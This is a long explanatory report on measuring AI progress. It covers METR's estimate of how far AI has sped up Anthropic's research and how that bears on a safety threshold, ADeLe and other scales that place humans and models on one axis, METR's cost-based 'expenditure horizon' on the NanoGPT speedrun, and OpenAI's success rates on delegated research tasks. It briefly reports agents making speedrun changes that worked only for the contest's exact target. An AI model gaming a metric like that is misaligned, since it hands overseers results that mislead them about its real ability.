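Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller compared with other companies' progress than with its own past. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic gained about 10 points a year from Claude 2 to Sonnet 4.5, while the best models from any developer gained about 16 a year from April 2024. A new pace of 19 points a year would be 1.9 times Anthropic's old pace but only 1.2 times the frontier's. Bot Mutiny reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.4 times when it included models from all developers.

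Anthropic may have sped up because it was behind and catching up. Developers who trail can adopt methods that others have already shown to work, so they may improve quickly for a while without the whole field moving faster. The index may also have understated Anthropic's earlier progress. In either case, its earlier slope would be too low a standard for judging its later progress.

METR's alternative explanation is that Anthropic tuned its models to benchmarks less than its rivals did. Tuning raises test scores more than it raises ability. If rivals did more of it before October 2025, their old slopes were too steep, and the figure of 1.4 would be too low. Testing old models from several developers on tasks that nobody could have trained for would help decide between these explanations. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked what he could with public data. According to Rodriguez, Tadepalli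 expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced.

The comparison with all developers is more useful for forecasting AI progress in general, because one company's speed-up may come from catching up with its rivals, which it can do only once. Anthropic's own pace matters more for judging the risks inside the company, because a company whose models suddenly improve twice as fast has half as long to test each advance, whatever its rivals are doing.

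### Spending and the share due to AI

Soon after Mythos appeared, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have increased the computing power for that round of training by an unusually large amount. This would bring future gains forward, but the company couldn't keep increasing its spending at that rate. He noted that Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large.

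METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was already using more compute every year before October 2025, and the old slope includes the effect of that growth, so compute could explain a steeper line only if it had started growing faster. This finding is compatible with Ord's point, because a company can put an unusually large share of its compute into one model without increasing the total any faster than before.

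METR had expected a large acceleration to be hard to achieve, because each gain tends to require more effort than the last and progress depends heavily on computing power. Something else would have had to grow remarkably fast. Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't account for how long it has lasted. METR likewise thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since.

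The estimate of 80% refers to the increase in pace. If Anthropic went from one year of progress per year to two, AI supplied about 0.8 of the additional year and other causes supplied 0.2. Without AI, the company would still have progressed 1.2 times as fast as before. This is a guess about a situation that nobody observed, and most of the evidence behind it is unpublished. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues that the public debate gives too much weight to the benchmark scores, because they are just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish, not the main part.

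### Staff who report being twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees describe a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls and interviews, staff who used the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express reports that this is double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as the company's.

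Both figures could be right. Suppose AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and doesn't affect the other half. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes about 54, with 50 spent on the unaffected half, so the researcher finishes it 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would go only twice as fast. Waiting for experiments to run and deciding what to try next can hold back a whole company in the same way.

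The reference level in these polls is also hard to define. Employees have to imagine how much they would have done without AI, on projects they might never have started without it. One employee told METR that colleagues find promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing what works. There may be no sensible answer to how long that would have taken by hand.

In an earlier survey, METR (2026) asked people separately about speed and value. The median participant reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. When asked the same question about different dates, participants estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. METR doubts that even these smaller figures are accurate.

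Counts of finished work don't depend on people's memory. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. AI systems may write longer code for the same job, in which case this count overstates the gain. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, used standard economic models to estimate what the increase implies for research. He concludes that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He presents this as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

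All this evidence supports the claim that AI speeds up Anthropic's work. It doesn't narrow the estimate much, because doubling output per researcher doesn't necessarily double how fast models improve.

### A safety threshold of two years in one

The size of the speed-up matters for Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Rodriguez describes this as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development and to have made its models much harder to steal.

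The company's estimates came close to this threshold during 2026.

| Document | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| August risk report, public version | Less than 2 |
| August risk report, private version (METR's calculation from one indicator) | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR's assessment, November | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |

In a spring review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

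The public and private versions of the August report gave different impressions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that the overall speed-up had plausibly passed 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

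The measurements are far too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the old pace was 10 points a year, a ratio of 1.97 means a new pace of 19.7, and lowering the old pace to 9.85 would raise the ratio to 2. The choice of starting model in the earlier table changes the old pace by much more than that. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore treats it as plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the early-warning threshold, while agreeing with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

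It also matters whether the threshold counts all progress or only the part that AI causes. Rodriguez says AI has to cause the doubling. In METR's central figures, AI raised the pace from 1.2 to 2 times the old one, a factor of 1.7. If 80% of the increase always came from AI, the total pace would have to reach 2.7 times the old one before AI alone had doubled it, which is still within the range METR considers possible. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

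Anthropic has since reached the same conclusion. According to Rodriguez, the company stated in its latest filing for a stock-market listing that it had crossed the threshold, citing its current pace and what it expects from its next models. It said it was evaluating the implications but did not announce what it would do.

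## Placing several groups of people on one scale with AI models

A developer's past pace shows how fast its models improve but not how they compare with people. A single human baseline allows that comparison at only one level. A chart with several human levels can show when AI systems passed each one and how long they took to get from one to the next. Such a chart is hard to draw because different groups rarely take the same tests. For example, pupils are tested in school surveys, while physicists answer questions that most adults couldn't solve.

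### Rating what each question demands

ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels") avoids this problem by rating the questions. The ADeLe paper, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026. It lists 18 things that can make a question hard. Eleven are mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds, and five are areas of knowledge. The last two are how unusual the question is and how long a competent person takes to answer it ("volume").

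A written guide describes levels from 0, where the question doesn't need the ability, to 5 and above. In the academic subjects, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. To make levels comparable across abilities, the designers used the rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(level − 1) should be able to answer, which means nearly everyone at level 1, one in ten at level 2 and one in 10,000 at level 5.

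The same question can have very different ratings for different abilities. In a well-known psychological test, somebody moves a girl's marble while she is away, and the test-taker has to say where she will look for it. This question may be level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way. On a sample that five people also rated, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with their consensus.

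To find a model's ability in natural science, for example, the researchers take the questions whose demand for natural science is at least as high as their demand for any other ability. They calculate the share the model solves at each level and fit a logistic curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%, much as METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and solved 62% of the questions used to estimate it. If the test contained 500 copies of every level-5 question, that score would drop below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would be the same.

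Results from other models don't affect the ability either. The ADeLe Team contrasts this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), whose scale can shift whenever new models or benchmarks are added.

The ratings also help to predict results. The researchers trained a program to estimate, from a question's ratings, how likely a given model was to solve it. Given one question that the model solved and one that it failed, the program gave the solved one the higher chance about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 81% for kinds of task left out of its training and 75% for whole benchmarks left out. This is good evidence for the ratings but weaker evidence for the ability scores, because the program didn't use them.

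The claim that ADeLe has a ratio scale, on which level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3, is doubtful. The justification is that doubling the level halves the log-odds of success, but this isn't generally true of a logistic curve. For a model with an ability of 6, the log-odds are proportional to 6 minus the level, so they halve from level 2 to level 4 but fall to zero from level 3 to level 6.

### Eighth-grade pupils and graduate knowledge

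By 2026, researchers had ADeLe scores for 21 models and could plot them by release date. They combined the 18 demands into ten groups and added human levels from TIMSS, the international survey of school mathematics and science. The survey's records give the share of 13- to 14-year-olds who solved each of 183 questions.

The records did not follow individual pupils through all the questions, so the researchers defined a hypothetical pupil who solves every question that at least 20% of real pupils solved and fails the rest. This pupil roughly represents someone at the edge of the top fifth. Real pupils have weak topics and make careless mistakes, so the hypothetical pupil is probably a little stronger than a real one of the same rank.

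The best models passed the invented pupil between mid-2023 and mid-2024 in all seven groups that allowed a comparison. In 2024 and 2025, they reached level 5 in subject knowledge, which means they could solve most questions that require graduate-level knowledge. They made in roughly a year the progress that takes a person about ten years of education. But the link between level 5 and graduates comes only from the wording of ADeLe's guide. No graduates took the questions, so a real group of graduates might score above or below 5.

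Nearly all the trends look linear, with attention as a possible exception. This is partly because of how the levels are spaced. Except at the bottom of the scale, each level of volume represents ten times as much human working time as the one below, and level 5 starts at 16 hours. A straight line in volume therefore means exponential growth in hours, as on METR's chart. If the rule of thumb holds, the same applies to the other abilities, and a gain of one level a year means that each year's best model can answer questions that only a tenth as many people can answer as the year before. Plotted as a share of people, the trend would be a curve, falling from 10% to 1% to 0.1%.

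The scores of the newest models are also the least reliable. No question in the collection is rated above 5, so any ability estimate above that level comes from extending the curve. To keep the curve from staying flat, the preprint adds an artificial point with no successes at level 20 and gives it half the total weight. For a model that solves most level-5 questions, the estimate depends heavily on that choice.

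The tests cover only text, without tools, and the 21 models include none of Anthropic's Claude models. The method can also attribute a failure to the wrong ability. Suppose a question demands level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in natural science, and a model has abilities of 6 and 1. The model will probably fail because it lacks the science, but the method counts this as a failure in mathematics because that is the higher demand.

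### Levels tied to the world population

ADeLe's rule of thumb about how many people can answer a question was an educated guess. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* tries to replace it with estimates:

level = −log_B(p)

Here *p* is the share of the world's population that would answer the question correctly, and *B* is the base, which sets how far apart the levels are. With a base of 10, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, and one that 1% can answer is at level 2.

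Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity. The human results come from school surveys held between 2003 and 2011, an online reasoning test called ICAR, British adults aged 40 to 69, and 189 residents of the United States and Britain. The researchers therefore use a language model to estimate the whole world's success rate on each question, given the question, a description of the people who took it and their success rate. For example, 19% of 15-year-olds in the PISA survey solved a problem about walking speed. The model estimates the chance that a random person in 2025 would solve it, allowing for age, health, schooling and forgetting.

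To check the method, the researchers gave language models the results of a subgroup, such as one country's pupils, and asked them to estimate the success rate of the full sample, which the researchers already knew. The table compares these estimates with a baseline that uses the subgroup's own rate.

| Test | Average error, language models | Average error, subgroup's own rate | Correlation, language models | Correlation, subgroup's own rate |
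|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3–4 points | 7 points | 0.92–0.98 | 0.95 |
| TIMSS | 12–16 points | 13 points | 0.53–0.71 | 0.83 |

The language models roughly halved the error on ICAR, but on TIMSS they ranked the questions less accurately than the unadjusted rates did. They did best for a cluster of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, with a correlation of about 0.59. For a cluster that included Singapore, Korea, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was about 0.02. Because the method works mainly for English-speaking countries, it is a poor guide to the world population.

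The final step, from a full sample to the whole world, cannot be checked against known answers, and the language models' estimates for it differed widely. On TIMSS questions, one model's estimates for the world differed from the pupils' success rates by an average of 9 percentage points, while four others' differed by 43 to 45. If 60% of pupils solved a question, the world's rate could be about 51% or about 16%, depending on the model. With a base of 10, the question would be at level 0.3 or level 0.8.

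Despite these problems, the estimates raise serious doubt about whether ADeLe's levels are equally spaced. The researchers calculated the base that best fits each ability. The last column of the next table uses that base to show how many times more people would succeed at level 1 than at level 5.

| Ability | Fitted base | Drop from level 1 to level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 1,000,000 times |
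| Attention | 17 | 87,000 times |
| *ADeLe's rule of thumb* | *10* | *10,000 times* |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 670 times |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 9 times |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 2.5 times |

A model that gains a level in attention may thus overtake far more people than one that gains a level in spatial reasoning. The exact bases are not very reliable. For understanding minds, questions with higher ratings even appeared easier, probably because there were too few of them.

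The paper uses the whole world's population as its reference and acknowledges that, because this includes babies and people with dementia, the average is easier to beat than that of healthy, educated adults. It argues that the population only fixes the unit, as the Earth's size once fixed the metre, and that any group can then be placed on the scale. This defence works for a chart that shows the groups separately, but it doesn't justify a headline that says AI is "above human level" without naming the group.

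### Human groups entered as if they were models

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added real human scores, rather than estimated ones, to the benchmark results used to calculate the ECI, and treated each group of people as another model. Fitting the index to the combined results gives each group a capability score. The table uses the units of the paper that introduced the index. At their pace since April 2024, the best models gain one unit in about a year and a half.

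| Group | Capability | Human results used | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | 3 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 4 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 3 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 2 | Not reached in the Lab's data |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 2 | October 2027 (forecast) |

Domain experts score level with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scores 2.81, slightly below a committee of experts. The forecast for when models will reach the level of top performers has a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028 and assumes that the trend of the best models continues in a straight line.

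The Lab gives no such interval for the groups, although their positions are the weakest part of the analysis. "Top performer" combines the best player's score on a geography benchmark with one mathematician's score on a mathematics test. The mathematician is a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The generalists' result on the same test comes from a single doctoral student in computer science. If either person had scored lower, the level for their whole group would have moved.

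One study found that experts score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and another found 81%. On a benchmark with a discrimination of 2, which is within the usual range in these units, the difference corresponds to about 0.3 units of capability. At the best models' pace of improvement since April 2024, that uncertainty shifts the crossing date by more than five months. The generalists scored 22% on the same questions, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. GPQA's designers selected these questions partly because most non-experts got them wrong, so the result exaggerates the gap between generalists and experts.

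Even so, the series is more informative than any single date in it. The average human, the generalist and the expert are each about one unit apart, and AI systems took one to two years for each step. The forecast is that the next two units, from expert to top performer, would take two to three years. The ADeLe results are broadly compatible with this series, since AI systems passed good eighth-graders in 2023–2024 and reached graduate-level knowledge in 2024–2025. Moving the date for any one human level by half a year would not change this sequence.

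A reader of the Lab's report objected that average people, generalists and experts are all still employable, so AI cannot have passed them. The Lab replied that its levels apply only to technical and scientific benchmark tasks. The reply is fair, but a label such as "domain expert" encourages readers to interpret the levels more broadly.

### From percentile bands to profiles

Named levels for AI are older than these projects. In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a widely cited set in *Levels of AGI* (artificial general intelligence). An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The scheme applied these levels separately to narrow and general systems.

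We can convert the bands to the world-population scale if we know how common the skill is. Suppose one person in 1,000 has the skill, and nobody without it does better than anyone who has it.

| Band | Share of the world at or above it | Level with base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 1 in 2,000 | 3.3 |
| Expert | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
| Virtuoso | 1 in 100,000 | 5 |

For a skill that one person in ten has, the same three bands would be at levels 1.3, 2 and 3. An "expert" system could therefore be better than all but one in 10,000 people at one task and all but one in 100 at another. Setting the bands also requires a distribution of skilled people's results on every task, which the small human studies behind most benchmarks can't provide, because a group of ten is too small to show where the 99th percentile lies.

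A single named level also becomes less useful as AI approaches it. The essay *Summits and Goalposts* cites Helen Toner's argument that "AGI" was a helpful term while all systems were far from it. Today's systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so the term no longer indicates a single direction of progress.

Most newer schemes use a profile of several abilities. The ADeLe Team reviews three such schemes. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) take their categories from a standard theory of human intelligence and turn the results into a percentage. In June 2025 the OECD published scales on which experts place each system. Google DeepMind published a new list of abilities in March 2026. The ADeLe Team criticises all three because none rates individual questions and then tests whether the ratings predict success. It still considers the OECD's expert judgements a simpler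 account that is useful for policymakers.

Any list of mental abilities reflects a choice about how to divide up the mind. The supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* acknowledges that all such lists are "culture-laden". The ADeLe Team argues that the initial choice matters little as long as researchers check which abilities predict results. This is a good defence of using a list for prediction, but a different list could still change which human levels a model appears to have passed.

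### What one average hides

Suppose one model has an ability of 5 in knowledge and 3 in reasoning, and another has 3 in knowledge and 5 in reasoning. Both average 4. If a group of people has an ability of 4 in both, the first model has passed them only in knowledge and the second only in reasoning, but both models' averages equal the group's.

ADeLe found that a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size. Training models to reason at length improved their logical and quantitative reasoning, their ability to pick out relevant information and, more surprisingly, their understanding of people's minds, though this last result rests on only about 300 questions. Small reasoning models gained these abilities too but remained weak in knowledge.

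Profiles can also settle some disputes. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* reports that contradictory claims about whether AI can reason came from tests that demanded very different levels of the same abilities. A model with an ability of 4 will seem able to reason on a test at level 2 but unable to on a test at level 6.

### Tasks that people and models find hard

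Placing people and AI models on one scale requires assuming that tasks have roughly the same order of difficulty for both. A person who can solve a PhD-level chemistry problem can almost certainly answer an everyday question about space and time, but an AI model may solve the chemistry problem and get the everyday question wrong.

When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used all 38 benchmarks, the average human scored above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert. The index gives a lot of credit for solving tasks that are hard for AI models. Average people earned this credit because they had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people but have been hard for AI. The experts had mostly taken difficult science tests, so they had no chance to earn the same credit.

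The main analysis therefore leaves out eight benchmarks and keeps those on which human and AI difficulty roughly agree. The groups then fall in the expected order, but this isn't evidence that the scale works for people, because the Lab chose the benchmarks for that agreement. In another analysis, the Lab kept all the benchmarks and added guessed scores for tests that some groups hadn't taken. Most of the expert groups moved back above the average human. This suggests that missing data causes much of the problem, and that giving the same people both easy and hard tests would help.

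*From Human-Level AI Tales* is more optimistic about a shared scale. It cites earlier work on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, in which people and AI models both failed more often as the tasks became harder. The two findings are compatible, because knowing that longer sums are harder for everyone doesn't tell us whether a sum is harder than a question about where a ball will roll. It is therefore safest to place human levels on a scale for one kind of task, which is another reason to prefer a profile to a single index.

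### Human norms that age

Even a well-measured human level becomes out of date. Publishers of IQ tests, for example, set the average score of a sample of people at 100, but average scores on a given test rose by about three points a decade in the United States over much of the twentieth century. The average person would therefore score about 106 against norms that were 20 years old. An AI system that scored 103 on the same test would be above the average person when the norms were set, but below the average person 20 years later.

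Researchers still dispute how much of the rise reflects higher intelligence and how much reflects better schooling or familiarity with such puzzles. The cause affects what the score means, but the rise changes the crossing date on that test either way.

Levels based on a share of the population become outdated in the same way. Suppose that better education doubles the number of people who can answer a question, from one in 1,000 to one in 500. With a base of 10, the question drops from level 3 to level 2.7, although the question is the same. A model that could only just solve it would also drop by 0.3 levels.

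The world-population project uses TIMSS questions from 2003 and 2011 and relies on the language model to adjust the results to 2025. Today's pupils, unlike those tested then, can learn from chatbots, which could raise or lower their scores. A level labelled "eighth-graders" needs new measurements every few years, ideally including some of the old questions, while one labelled "eighth-graders in 2011" stays accurate without them.

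### Raising a level after AI has passed it

Critics of AI are often accused of moving the goalposts, which means treating a task as proof of intelligence until AI can do it and then demanding something harder. *Summits and Goalposts* borrows a test for this from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe kept adding circles to the planets' paths, which accounted for past observations but predicted nothing new. By contrast, when Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers used the theory to calculate where an unseen planet would have to be, and found Neptune there. By this standard, raising the reference level is legitimate if it comes with an explanation of what the old level missed and a prediction that could turn out wrong.

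People can be honest in adding a new requirement even if nobody mentioned it before. In the essay's example, a class discussed whether people can be friends with a chatbot, given that many human friendships exist only in text. One student realised how hurtful it would be if an online friend was nearby and didn't suggest meeting. The expectation that a friend would want to meet had always been part of the friendship, but the student noticed it only once AI could supply everything else.

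The essay's main example of legitimate change is the ARC-AGI series, because each version states in advance which abilities it tests and what would count as success. Scores on the third version had risen sharply by September 2026, which confirmed that AI models could reach the target.

The defence is limited because designers generally look for tasks that current systems fail, so AI will start far below people on each new test no matter how much it has improved. The time AI needs to close the gap is more informative than its starting score, and that time has been shrinking. Models took about five years to reach typical human scores on the first ARC-AGI benchmark and about a year on the second. On the third they took half a year, though only with the harness that preserves their reasoning.

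Raising a level can be a correction or an evasion, depending on what happens to the old one. If researchers measured the people badly, they should replace the level and recalculate the date when AI reached it. If the measurement was sound but the test turned out to mean less than people thought, AI still reached the old level, and the new one should be added to the chart as another line. For example, a critic might say that a model with expert scores on GPQA is still not a scientist because it cannot plan an experiment. This objection is reasonable if the critic accepts the GPQA result and says in advance which experiment would count. It is an evasion if the critic denies that AI has reached any expert level, or names a harder experiment each time a model succeeds.

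The same standard applies to people who want to conclude that AI has succeeded. Someone who sets the expert level at 81% and then switches to 70% after a model scores 75% has also changed the target after seeing the result, even though both figures come from real experts.

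## Records, costs and workplace tasks as references

Reference levels can also come from real work. Researchers can measure AI systems against the best solution people have found to a practical problem, the tasks that a company's staff give to AI, or the performance of someone doing the same job without AI. These references all change as AI improves, because AI systems contribute to the best solution, staff delegate different tasks, and fewer people are willing to work without AI.

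### The budget at which people become cheaper

METR (July 2026) proposed comparing AI agents and people by what they achieve with the same amount of money. On a small budget, agents tend to improve a solution more than people do, but on larger budgets they stop finding improvements while people continue to find them. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and people achieve the same improvement. An agent with a horizon of $3,000 is better value than a person for a $1,000 project and worse value for a $10,000 one.

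METR compares possible improvements to apples on a tree. An agent quickly picks the apples it can reach, so a second run finds few left to pick, while a person can climb higher and reach more.

In another note from that month, METR (2026) describes two simpler ways to include cost. One compares models' scores at a fixed budget, and the other compares the budgets they need to reach a fixed score. The second method gives no number for a model that never reaches the chosen score. The expenditure horizon doesn't require choosing a budget or a score, but it does require an estimate of what people would achieve for the money.

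METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on the same eight processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes. METR (2026) had argued in April that such contests are useful references because their long history gives a rough idea of how much human effort the progress took.

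To estimate the cost of that effort, METR interviewed two leading contributors. They had spent 142 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8% improvement, or about 14 hours per 1%. A language model that read the code and discussions estimated 10 hours per 1% for recent records. On the six records with both estimates, the contributors' total was 1.58 times the language model's. Multiplying the 10 hours by 1.58 gives about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, each 1% improvement costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

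The true amount of work per record may well be higher, because one contributor spent about 500 more hours over the year thinking about the contest and discussing ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that adds about 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours of direct work that the six records took.

METR then had six AI models start from record 78 and work alone for up to five days, each with a budget of up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their solutions, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a final gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%.

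The horizon is the budget at which

budget = agent's gain in % × human cost of a 1% gain

Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.3% after spending $3,300, and the same gain would have cost as much in human labour. METR's own check shows that this result depends heavily on the price of human labour.

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
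| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

When the human price rises from $1,000 to $2,500, the horizon of Opus 4.8 becomes 27 times as long and passes that of GPT-5.5. At $1,000, people catch up before the agents have found their main improvements, so the horizon mostly reflects how quickly the agents start. It mostly reflects the agents' eventual gains at higher prices. The $14,400 figure also exceeds the largest budget METR tested, so it depends on how the agent's curve would have continued.

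The agents' costs include experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of most totals, while the human price covers only labour. METR left out the contributors' computing costs because each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on all their records. METR doesn't expect a cheaper setup to lengthen the agents' horizons much, since they would still run out of good ideas.

Some of the agents' gains were also of little use outside the contest. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected several changes, such as freezing part of the model just before the finish, because they worked only for the contest's exact target.

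Agents look much cheaper on tasks they can finish. Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what people would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have become longer. If half the attempts succeed, each success would cost about 6% of what a person would, plus the cost of checking the results. This is compatible with METR's finding because time horizons are measured on tasks that end in success or failure, while an agent in the speedrun can always spend more money looking for another improvement.

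### Starting from a record that agents helped to set

The results also depend on the record from which the agents start. Record 78 already included work by AI, such as record 72. If earlier agents have made some of the improvements that a new agent could find, the new agent has fewer left to make. Suppose Opus 4.8 could have gained 3% from a version that no agent had worked on. At $2,500 per 1%, its horizon could have been up to $7,500 instead of $3,300, even though the model would be the same.

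Starting from a much earlier record would also have changed the human price. Until about record 19, contributors mostly adopted techniques that others had already developed, and each 1% gain cost only about $200. At that price, an agent that gained 10% would have a horizon of at most $2,000. It would have achieved far more than Opus 4.8 did from record 78, but its horizon would be shorter because people could make the same progress so cheaply.

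The best starting point would therefore be after record 19 but before agents began to contribute. But newer models may have been trained on text about the later records. METR originally started some models from record 12, set in November 2024, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements", including one from record 14. METR doesn't use those runs as evidence. None of the models it tested showed any knowledge of records after number 78.

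The contest is hard to use for measuring a long trend. If METR tests each new model from the latest record, improvements already made by earlier agents will make the new models look weaker. If it always starts from record 78, the answers will eventually be in future models' training data. Companies could avoid both problems by using private optimisation tasks that people have worked on for years, provided they kept old versions and records of the effort.

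The published horizons are also out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test didn't include newer models such as Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8. This gain in exploring unfamiliar games may carry over to finding new optimisations, but nobody has published a speedrun result that shows it.

### Research tasks that staff delegate

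AI companies can also measure how often agents succeed at the work their own staff give them. In September 2026, OpenAI published success rates for January to July, and in November it published a longer series of new estimates.

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded in each session and estimated how long a person would have needed. Nobody timed people on these tasks. OpenAI excluded sessions with an uncertain outcome, and its chart left out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users. If uncertain outcomes are more common on difficult tasks, excluding them raises the reported success rate.

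The September and November figures also measure different things. In the September data, a task could count as a success even if a person stepped in, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. The November figures count tasks that agents completed on their own. Joining the two series would make agents appear to get worse when the definition changed.

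Success varies widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), their success rate was 72% for answering technical questions but only 29% for building training and test environments. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives broader August-to-October averages of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

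Because of these differences, the average success rate can change even if the agents don't. At the October success rates, the average is 52% if staff delegate equal amounts of monitoring and model-running code. It rises to 66% if monitoring grows to three quarters of the work, and falls to 39% if monitoring shrinks to one quarter.

Staff may learn which tasks agents do well and delegate more of those, which makes progress look faster. They may also trust better agents with harder work, which makes it look slower. OpenAI's September report found that staff were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. Separating tasks by length removes part of the effect of changing delegation, but two three-hour tasks can still differ greatly in difficulty. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers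 delegate may explain some of the improvement, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) makes the same point.

OpenAI could estimate the size of this effect by recalculating October's average with March's mix of tasks. A better check would be to have every new model repeat a fixed sample of old tasks, with the company's code restored to its state at the time of each task.

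### Minutes at work and hours on benchmarks

The 80% horizons that Naam calculated from company data are 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates from benchmarks are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The Google figure comes from a similar chart that Google published when it released Gemini 4 Argon. That chart covers only one period, so it shows no trend.

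The forecasting scenario *AI 2027* was even further off, by a factor of more than 100. Naam concludes that the charts are badly misleading about real work. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses his chart to question forecasts that extend benchmark trends to predict very powerful AI soon.

METR's description of its tasks answers part of Naam's criticism. A two-hour task on its scale is one that a new hire or freelancer with little knowledge of the project could do in two hours. If OpenAI's classifier instead estimated times for the experts who may be ten times faster, that alone could explain a factor of 10, leaving a gap of 3.3 times for OpenAI and 4.1 for Google. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, those gaps equal about six or seven months of progress instead of 18 or 19. But OpenAI defines the estimate only as the time a human would take, so outsiders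 can't tell how much of the gap comes from this difference in speed.

METR also expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of valuable work, so a 33-fold difference doesn't show that its measurements are wrong. Naam mainly argues against forecasters who apply the benchmark horizon directly to AI research, and the difference does count against them.

The choice of an 80% success rate also matters. One can roughly fit METR's curve to OpenAI's published rates by treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

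| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
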